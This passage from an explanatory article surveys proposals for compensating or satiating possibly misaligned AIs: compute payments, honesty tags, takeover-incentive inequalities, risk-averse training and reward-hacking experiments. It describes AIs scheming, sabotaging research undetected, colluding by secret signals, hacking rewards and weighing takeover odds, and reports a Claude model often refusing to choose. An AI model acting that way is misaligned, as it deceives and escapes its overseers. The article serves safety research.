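Compute is valuable to an AI because it increases what the AI can do, and paying an AI in compute is risky for the same reason. A misaligned AI could use an hour of processor time to look for security flaws or plan an escape. Carlsmith accepts that such payments can conflict with other safety measures. *Let's compensate misaligned AIs* would allow the AI to use its compute only in a secure environment. It suggests that an AI that confesses should at least get an "easy retirement", running slowly in that environment.

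Confining the compute to a sealed cluster reduces the risk but also makes the payment less attractive. An AI that enjoys mathematics loses little by doing it there, but one that wants to change the outside world gains almost nothing from thinking if it can never act on its conclusions or share them. Sealed compute therefore suits AIs whose wishes are fairly harmless, which are probably not the ones people most need to bargain with. For the others, a developer could spend money on an acceptable cause that the AI cares about.

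Developers could also learn about an AI's goals from how it uses its compute. Carlsmith imagines an AI that has always claimed to want only to help its users. Its developers offer it free use of a secure computer and promise not to punish or retrain it for what it does there. If it starts working on something bizarre, they learn that its claim was false and get some idea of what to offer next. A cautious schemer might foresee this and spend the time on helpful projects, so helpful use would be much weaker evidence about its goals than bizarre use.

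### Whether an AI would believe the offer

Developers often test AIs in invented situations, some of which include false offers. A model that has learned about such tests has good reason to suspect that an offer of processor time is also false. Developers also control almost everything a model sees. Training on invented facts, which Højmark and colleagues used in their experiments, is one of the things Redwood Research says could make AIs distrust real offers.

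A larger payment can make up for some doubt about whether the AI will be paid. An AI that would accept a guaranteed hour of processor time might want two hours if it thought it had only an even chance of being paid. But an offer that is too generous can itself look suspicious.

Carlsmith separates the problem of making a promise true from the problem of giving the AI evidence that it is true. A developer can easily keep a promise to provide an hour of compute this afternoon, because it controls the computers. A payment 20 years from now, after AI has transformed the economy, is much harder to guarantee, since the company may no longer exist. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about convincing a capable AI that a sound promise is true, because an AI that is good at recognising fake situations should also be able to recognise real ones.

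Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* proposes a string of text that a company would never use when deceiving a model. *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, develops this idea into a pair of tags that the company would put around any statement it vouches for. Only a few authorised staff could use the tags, software would filter them out of everyone else's messages, and training would teach the model to reject near-copies of them. The company would log every use, and a compliance officer would publish a quarterly report.

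The policy would allow false statements between the tags in two cases. Training data taken from the wider world could contain them, so that models could read honest discussions of the policy. A company could also use them to test a model that had to withstand any possible input, but only after training that model not to trust the tags.

Outside the tags, the company could still run deceptive experiments, but it would make sure the models it deploys know about the policy. It would not make false offers of cooperation to versions that don't know about it. It would also keep the weights of deployed models and records of the experiments, so that it could later compensate models it had misled. These rules would prevent some useful tests, because researchers learn a lot from seeing how an AI responds to a situation it believes is real.

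The company selects the data from which a model learns about the honesty policy, so it could fake the evidence. Forethought hopes that advanced models will be able to tell real public discussion from forgeries, or will think it unlikely that a company would bother to fake so much of it. A record of payments would also help. The $100 bounty was partly an attempt to start one, and the researchers made the donation in cryptocurrency so that anyone could verify it.

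### Recognising good conduct

If an AI sabotages research undetected, it can collect the same payment as an AI that worked honestly. In Lo and Zhao's terms, r falls towards zero. Developers can avoid this problem by paying for things they can check. If an AI reports a security flaw, an engineer can confirm that the flaw exists. If it reveals a secret signal for colluding with other AIs, researchers can send the signal and see how those AIs respond.

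Transformer points out that an AI offered $5,000 for each piece of evidence of its past scheming might scheme more so that it has more evidence to sell. A developer could refuse to pay for anything that happened after the offer, but would then have to work out when each scheme took place. Confessing can also leave the AI worse off, because its developers may respond by retraining it or withdrawing it from use. Any offer of payment therefore has to include some protection against that.

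Carlsmith and Redwood Research suggest delaying payment for conduct that nobody can check now. Developers would save copies of today's AIs, and people with much better tools would one day work out which of them had cooperated and pay those. This could discourage even perfectly hidden sabotage. The offer appeals only to AIs that care about the distant future, but those AIs also have the strongest reason to scheme. An AI with short-term goals would need prompt payment, for work that someone can check promptly.

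Carlsmith adds that a benefit can help even if every AI receives it. Suppose the law guarantees all AIs an hour of free processor time a day for as long as people remain in charge. An AI that secretly misbehaves still gets its hour, but one that helps overthrow the legal order risks losing all its future hours. The guarantee gives AIs a reason to prefer a world run by people, though it does little to discourage small acts of sabotage.

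### An AI that can take more than it is offered

A sufficiently powerful AI could ignore an offer of one computing cluster and seize all of them. *Let's compensate misaligned AIs* expresses the choice as an inequality. An AI cooperates if

C × W > (T − C) × d

C is the value to the AI of what people offer, and T is the value of a world in which AIs take over. W is the probability that people stay in control even if this AI defects, and d is how much its defection raises the chance of a takeover.

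Suppose T is 100 and people offer something worth 20. An early AI can raise the chance of takeover by only 5 percentage points, and people would stay in control 85 per cent of the time even if it tried. The left side is 17 and the right side is 4, so the AI cooperates. A stronger AI can raise the chance by 50 points, and people would then stay in control only 40 per cent of the time. The left side is now 8 and the right side is 40, so the AI defects. To get it to cooperate, people would have to offer something worth more than 55, over half the value of a takeover.

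For this reason, Carlsmith and Redwood Research both place most of their hope in early AIs. Redwood Research means a system with no more than about a 1 per cent chance of gaining significant control over the future. Such an AI should expect a more capable model to replace it soon. If the replacement takes over, it may have completely different goals and no reason to reward a predecessor it never made an agreement with. People may be more reliable partners because they already exist and can negotiate openly.

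This argument is weaker if the successor is likely to share the early AI's goals. T is then high, because the early AI would value the successor's victory almost as much as its own. *Let's compensate misaligned AIs* suggests varying how developers train each generation, so that two misaligned generations are less likely to want the same things. Other AIs might also make their own offers. Carlsmith warns that this could lead to a bidding war, in which people have to offer more and more to keep an AI on their side.

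The value of a deal with an early AI lies in what people do with its help, such as fixing the flaws it reveals or delaying a model it has shown to be dangerous. Even a successful deal does not in itself make a later AI safe. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* treats the obstacles to a deal as factors that roughly multiply. If there were an even chance each that the AI had something to gain, that people had something to gain, and that the two could trust each other, one deal in eight would go ahead.

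How much people would have to offer an AI to keep it from trying to take over depends mostly on how much it values additional resources. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* calculates that an AI that values every additional unit equally, and has an even chance of taking over, would have to be offered more than half the universe. An AI that gets most of what it wants from a single computing cluster would accept far less, and people could provide that much.

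## Rewards with a limit

The less an AI can gain by cheating, the less people have to offer it not to cheat. If it already has nearly all it can get of what it wants, even a modest offer may be enough. Bostrom's token proposal uses this idea, since the first token supplies nearly all the utility the AI could ever have. More recent proposals apply it to systems that developers can train.

A *bounded reward* has a maximum. The warehouse robot's reward is bounded if it earns 1 point per delivery, up to 10 a day. An agent earns a need-based or *homeostatic* reward by reducing a need, such as hunger, that grows back over time. The robot's reward would be homeostatic if it earned points for recharging, and more of them when its battery was emptier. *Satiation* means giving a system nearly all it can get of something it wants. The owner could satiate the robot by promising it all 10 delivery points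 every day unless it misbehaves. A designer chooses a bounded or homeostatic reward function before training, whereas satiation works only on a system that already wants something.

Setting a maximum reward does little by itself to prevent cheating. The agent with the delusion box had a maximum reward too, yet it gained by cheating. The incentive to cheat depends on the gap between the reward the system gets honestly and the most it could get.

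### Satisfying preferences that cost little

In Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* (2026), Alex Mallen proposes giving AIs nearly everything they want that takes little to provide, as long as they aren't caught undermining their developers' control. The best candidate is a high score, since developers can easily give an AI full marks from its grader. If an AI wants training to reinforce its behaviour, developers can calculate the update and never deploy the resulting model. They would have to give up far more to satisfy a wish to control the deployed model or disable monitoring.

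Mallen compares such preferences to hunger, which is compatible with being a good person but can lead people to steal if they have no honest way to eat. A hungry dog may work hard for a trainer who controls the food. But if the trainer can't see the dog, or someone has spilled food nearby, hunger makes the dog less helpful. Developers are in a similar position when they ask an AI for safety research they can't check.

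Punishing the AI might make things worse. The researcher Ajeya Cotra describes a scenario in which developers catch a capable AI cheating for reward and train against it. Each round of training favours cheating that is harder to detect, until the AI is confident enough to seize control. Mallen argues that the AI would have had much less reason to cheat if the developers had guaranteed it the reward.

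To find out how much to offer, developers would follow these steps:

1. Choose a task like those the AI will do in deployment.
2. Fix a neutral outcome for an AI that gets caught, such as no payment or the average reward from recent training.
3. Choose how fully to satisfy the AI, for example 99 per cent.
4. Offer it a choice between a guaranteed payment S, perhaps with a small bonus for good work, and a 99 per cent chance of whatever cheap thing it wants most, with the neutral outcome otherwise.
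5. Adjust S until the AI is roughly indifferent, then repeat this with other tasks.

Suppose the robot most wants a perfect score of 1, and the neutral outcome is a score of 0. If it is indifferent between a guaranteed 0.97 and a 99 per cent chance of 1, then S is 0.97. In deployment, the developers give it 0.97 on every task of that kind unless they catch it misbehaving.

The offers have to be real, which limits what developers can test. If an AI wants developers to store its weights permanently, they can't try different rewards on different tasks, because they will either store the weights or not. They would have to ask the AI about such preferences instead.

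### When takeover does not pay

Let the neutral outcome be worth 0 to the AI and the best cheap outcome 1. The payment S is then worth 0.99. If the AI gives a probability q to the developers keeping their promise, cooperating is worth 0.99 × q. If it gives a probability p to a successful takeover, and a failed one leaves it with the neutral outcome, taking over is worth p. Takeover therefore does not pay while

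p < 0.99 × q

With q at 0.90, the limit is 0.99 × 0.90 = 0.891, so the AI would need to be more than 89.1 per cent sure of success. Once the payment is this generous, increasing trust raises the limit much more than increasing the payment does. Raising q to 0.95 moves the limit to 0.941, while raising the payment's value to 0.999 moves it only to 0.899.

The inequality also assumes that a takeover would be worth no more to the AI than the best cheap outcome. If the AI had an ambition that made a successful takeover worth 10, the limit would fall from 89.1 to 8.9 per cent. An AI could also overestimate its chances of success. Mallen points out that the procedure measures how the AI responds to an artificial lottery, and the AI may treat uncertainty about its own abilities differently.

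Now suppose that cheap preferences make up 90 per cent of what the AI cares about and ambitious ones the other 10. Once the cheap preferences are satisfied, the ambitious ones determine most of the AI's decisions. On the same scale, cooperating is worth 0.9 × 0.99 × 0.9 = 0.80, so open rebellion still looks unattractive. The greater danger is misconduct that nobody will notice. The AI receives its reward whether it does good safety research or subtly spoils it, so its ambitious preferences can determine which it does. Mallen accepts that this could be a decisive reason not to satiate some systems. Developers would need evidence that nearly all of an AI's unintended preferences are cheap, which is much harder to get than evidence that some of them are.

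Satiation might also make an AI lazy. An AI that works for reward might give up after its code has failed the tests ten times. Developers could train it to work hard while satisfied, but it might then get used to the reward and want more. Mallen argues that laziness would at least suggest that the AI doesn't pursue reward competently enough to plan a takeover for it. The developers would still have a less useful AI, though.

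### The trial with Claude Opus 4.6

Mallen tried the procedure on Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model since replaced by newer ones. Mallen showed it a draft of the proposal and asked it to explain how the Stamp Act contributed to the American Revolution. The model could choose either a $50 donation to a charity, plus $5 for a good answer, or a 90 per cent chance of whatever cheap thing it wanted most.

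In one conversation, the model reluctantly chose the donation, saying this seemed the right thing to do and that it might not have stable preferences. Mallen had accidentally made the donation at least as good as the alternative, so the choice revealed little. Mallen corrected this mistake in the other conversation, and the model declined to choose. A summary of its reasoning included the words "I'm not a reward-seeker that secretly wants a number to go up". Mallen suspects the model thought such a preference would be unwelcome.

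Two conversations were too few to establish a price, whatever the model answered. The model had also read why the developers wanted to know, and the easy history question gave it little reason to cheat. Mallen paid anyway. In the published transcript the model chose the Against Malaria Foundation, but Mallen's account says the $55 went to GiveDirectly. This may be a mistake, but a developer who wanted AIs to trust its offers would need to avoid even small mistakes.

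### Training in a wish that developers can satisfy

Satiation reduces reward hacking only if the model hacks because it wants reward. A model that hard-codes test answers out of habit will keep doing so after its developer guarantees it the maximum score. Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* (2026) proposes giving the model a desire for a high score before reinforcement learning begins. If training then rewards a hack, it should strengthen this desire rather than a worse motive, much as a spillway carries floodwater past a dam. In deployment, the developer guarantees the maximum score, so the model's other motives determine what it does.

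This depends on those other motives surviving. A model driven only by a wish for a high score can still earn full reward, so that wish could displace the other motives during training. The model might also come to associate its new skills with seeking a score, and use them less once the wish is satisfied.

*Early-stage empirical work on "spillway motivations"* (2026) describes a first test with Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers trained the model on documents about PRISM-4, a fictional AI with this wish, and then on examples of how PRISM-4 would reason. During reinforcement learning, the model wrote programs for 93 problems, each with one faulty test, so it could earn full reward only by cheating. The prompt for these problems said that the model's wish for a score was unsatisfied. For 10 other problems, the prompt said that the model's score would be 1 whatever it did.

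The model cheated less when told its score was guaranteed, but only if it had learned from the examples of reasoning. Without them, it cheated as much as in training. Commenters pointed out that the model might have learned to cheat only under prompts like the one used in training. To test this, researchers could keep the training prompt and change only the few words about whether the score is guaranteed.

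### AIs that prefer a safe payment

Forethought takes a different approach, which could also work on ambitious AIs. It proposes training AIs to be *risk-averse* about resources such as money and compute, so that each additional unit is worth less to them. The ideal it suggests is

u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w)

where w is the AI's wealth in dollars and u is its utility. A sure $40 is worth slightly more to this AI than an even chance of $100 or nothing. Its utility can never exceed 1, and $394 already provides 98 per cent of that.

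Suppose the AI thinks a rebellion has a 50 per cent chance of winning it the universe, and that people are only 51 per cent likely to pay what they promise. Rebellion is worth 0.50, and an offer of $394 is worth slightly more, at 0.51 × 0.981. If the AI thought people were 90 per cent likely to pay, about $81 would be enough. Spread over time at a discount rate of 10 per cent a year, $394 is about 10 cents a day. But if the AI thinks payment is no more likely than a successful rebellion, no sum is large enough.

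The AI could also be too risk-averse. If the 0.01 in the formula were 0.1, it would rather steal $10 with a 99 per cent chance of success than accept the 51 per cent chance of $394. A much less risk-averse AI, with a coefficient of 0.000001, would need an offer of about $3.94 million. Forethought thinks this amount could still be affordable if the system is very capable.

Forethought recommends paying the AI in real resources, because a system that has enough reward points may still want many paper clips. It conjectures that training an AI to be risk-averse about money and compute would also limit how strongly it wants whatever they can buy. A rival bidder whom the AI trusts less would then struggle to win it over, even by offering the universe.

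### Confessions, warnings and refusals

Paying AIs to confess could reward misalignment, since an AI might scheme more to have more evidence to sell. One reply is to pay before learning anything about the AI's motives. A developer could give every AI $1,000 to spend as it liked, subject to safety checks, and see what it bought. An AI that wanted paper clips would buy some, and because every AI gets the same amount, none would gain by inventing a bad motive. As with any such deal, the AI would have to trust the developer.

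On Forethought's newsletter, a reader worried that risk-averse AIs would never attempt the small rebellions that fail but might warn people of danger. The reply was that an AI paid to provide compelling evidence of misalignment would give a similar warning without the damage. A developer would still have to take that evidence as seriously as a real attack.

Risk aversion could also conflict with an AI's other goals. An AI that cared only about human welfare and was risk-averse about it might refuse a very beneficial instruction because it slightly increased the chance of a terrible future. It might even try to drive humanity extinct to rule out a worse fate. Forethought therefore advises against combining this kind of risk aversion with the unrestricted pursuit of welfare, and Hewson's kindness formula comes close to that. Forethought expects fewer problems with an AI that mainly wants to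 follow instructions. Such an AI could still take sensible risks with its employer's money if its pay rewarded them, as bonuses do for hedge fund traders.

### Whether developers can train risk aversion

Developers can safely train an AI only on small gambles, but its risk aversion has to hold when it could win control of the world. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* (2026) reports on training Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to make risk-averse choices at low stakes and then testing it on hypothetical prizes up to 98 orders of magnitude larger. Before training, the model chose the safe option 2.45 per cent of the time. Two of the training methods raised this to about 65 and 67 per cent, and a third method raised it to 46 per cent. These are large increases, but a model that still gambles a third of the time would be a poor safeguard against takeover.

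Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, described the trait to the model instead of showing it correct choices. They wrote a list of first-person statements, such as one describing the model as risk-averse about its resources, and trained four open models to behave as though the list were always in their prompts. Statements about the model's character worked better than step-by-step procedures. After training, the two Gemma models were about as risk-averse without the list as they had been with it in their prompts. The two Qwen models changed less.

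When the researchers changed the format of the questions, the best versions of the Qwen models made the right choice 90 and 95 per cent of the time on average. Models trained on the original format did so 46 to 57 per cent of the time. But the larger Gemma model was too cautious on every question that tested its precise degree of risk aversion. Training also strengthened the preference for immediate rewards in all four models, which could be a problem if developers want to delay payment until they can check an AI's work.

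Developers would also be working against a recent trend toward risk neutrality in OpenAI's full-size models. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) measured how many guaranteed tokens a model valued as much as an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing. That number rose from 7.57 with GPT-4.1 to 9.49 with GPT-5.6, which the researchers count as exactly risk-neutral. Claude Opus 5 was more risk-averse, and Claude Opus 5.5 was so cautious that it often refused to choose. These were mostly hypothetical choices with even odds, so they may not predict what a model would do with a real chance of escaping control.

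### An agent that could reset its own needs

An agent should gain little by exploiting a reward that has a limit, but a learning algorithm may not discover this. Chase Metoyer tested this in *Satisfied, Not Solving* with a homeostatic reward. The agent had up to 640 steps to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal in a small grid. It earned 1 − 0.9 × t/640 for reaching the goal at step t, and nothing otherwise.

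The agent also had three needs, for seeing new views, picking things up and opening or closing doors. Each need started at 0.5, rose by a small amount g at every step up to a maximum of 1, and fell when the agent did the relevant thing. Metoyer combined the needs h₁, h₂ and h₃ into a single drive and rewarded the agent for reducing it:

D = h₁² + h₂² + h₃²

reward at step t = Dₜ − Dₜ₊₁

The drive starts at 3 × 0.5² = 0.75. Over an episode of T steps, the rewards add up to

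(D₀ − D₁) + (D₁ − D₂) + … + (D_(T−1) − D_T) = D₀ − D_T

All the terms in between cancel, much as they do with the potential-based bonuses of Ng and colleagues. The drive cannot fall below zero, so the total cannot exceed 0.75. With a discount factor γ, the total becomes

D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + … + γ^(T−2)D_(T−1)) − γ^(T−1)D_T

Everything after D₀ is a subtraction of something that is never negative, so the limit is still 0.75.

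In half of the main experiment, the agent had a button that set all three needs to zero. Pressing it on the first step gives the agent the full reward of 0.75. After that, each press only returns the reward the agent has lost as its needs grew. With g at 1/160, each need climbs from 0 to 0.1 in 16 steps if the agent does nothing to relieve it. The drive rises to 0.03, so the agent loses 0.03 in reward, and another press returns the same amount.

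An agent that fails to reach the goal therefore can't earn more than 0.75 in an episode, however often it presses the button. Reaching the goal in 17 steps, the median length of the shortest route, earns about 0.98 before discounting, and pressing the button first adds nearly all of the 0.75. Metoyer checked 200 layouts of the grid and found a solution for each that earned more than 0.75. In the best solutions he checked with the button available, the agent pressed it once or twice and then reached the goal.

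The agents did not do this. Metoyer trained them with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and counted a run as solved if the agent reached the goal at least 90 per cent of the time near the end of training. With the button, 2 of 80 runs solved the task, compared with 71 of 80 without it. On a second task with a key, a locked door and a ball, 0 of 20 runs succeeded with the button and 20 of 20 without it.

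Unlike the rats that pressed a lever compulsively, these agents spent between 6 and 27 per cent of their steps on the button. An agent choosing at random among its seven actions would spend 14 per cent. Their overall behaviour was close to random. They usually picked up the key but rarely opened the door. When Metoyer replayed the trained agents, they collected 93 to 96 per cent of the 0.75, but less than half of what the best solutions earned.

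Metoyer suggests that an agent acting at random presses often enough to keep its needs low, so it gets most of the available satisfaction before it has learned anything. The frequent small rewards from pressing would then obscure the rare reward for reaching the goal. The agent reached the goal at least once in all but one of the 80 runs, usually by chance, but it seldom learned to do so reliably. These results fit the explanation, which Metoyer did not test directly.

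### A price for pressing

In one setting, Metoyer charged the agent for each press:

| Price per press | Runs that solved the task | Median share of steps spent pressing |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 6.1% |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 4.3% |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 0.0% |

In a simplified version of the grid, the best policy stops pressing once the penalty exceeds 0.0114. The lowest penalty was below that threshold, and the next was well above it. The agents learned more slowly with a penalty of 0.1 than with a penalty of 1, but they all eventually solved the task.

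In this setting, 11 of 20 runs solved the task without any reward for satisfying needs, and all 20 solved it with that reward and no button. The need-based reward therefore helped a lot unless the agent could satisfy the needs by itself, in which case it was worse than no such reward.

Metoyer wrote down predictions before each round of experiments and grouped them into 23 hypotheses, nine of which failed. One failed hypothesis was that agents would keep pressing despite a penalty of 0.1. Metoyer expected 3 of 20 runs to solve the task, but all 20 did. Metoyer also expected agents to work faster if their needs grew back, but agents whose needs never grew back learned slightly sooner. The benefit therefore seems to have come from the one-off rewards for using the key and door.

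Several other failed predictions concerned agents without the button that kept dropping the key and picking it up again. This habit became common on the first task when needs grew quickly, although it lowered the agents' return because their other needs went unmet. Metoyer predicted that it would also be common on the second task, but almost every agent there had stopped by the end of training. In 1 of 80 runs, the agent still picked up the key about five times per episode, though it also solved the task. A formula for how often the habit would occur also failed. Another hypothesis was that the habit formed before agents found the goal, but starting them near the goal did not reduce it.

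### From a grid to a language model

The agents in the grid started with no skills, and the need-based reward shaped everything they learned. A language model that receives a guaranteed score in deployment already knows how to do its work. Its developers also control that score, whereas the agents in the grid could satisfy themselves at any time. We therefore can't use the figure of 2 in 80 to estimate how often satisfied language models would fail. The experiments used two small tasks and essentially one set of training parameters. Because of a bug, the agents also received no credit for doors in their first training episodes, and Metoyer could not determine how much this affected learning.

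The result weakens the inference that if cheating is not worthwhile, a trained system will not cheat. The 89.1 per cent limit and the $394 offer both describe what an AI would choose if it weighed its options correctly. The agent in the grid always had a better option but almost never learned to take it. This could matter if developers trained a satisfied model further to correct its laziness. Metoyer speculates that a score the model could set for itself might then drown out a rare reward for the task, especially with training methods that rescale rewards within groups of answers, but has not tested this.

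The penalty for each press would be hard to reproduce with a language model. In the grid, the program registered every press and could penalize it automatically, but a developer can penalize a language model for tampering with its score only after noticing the tampering.
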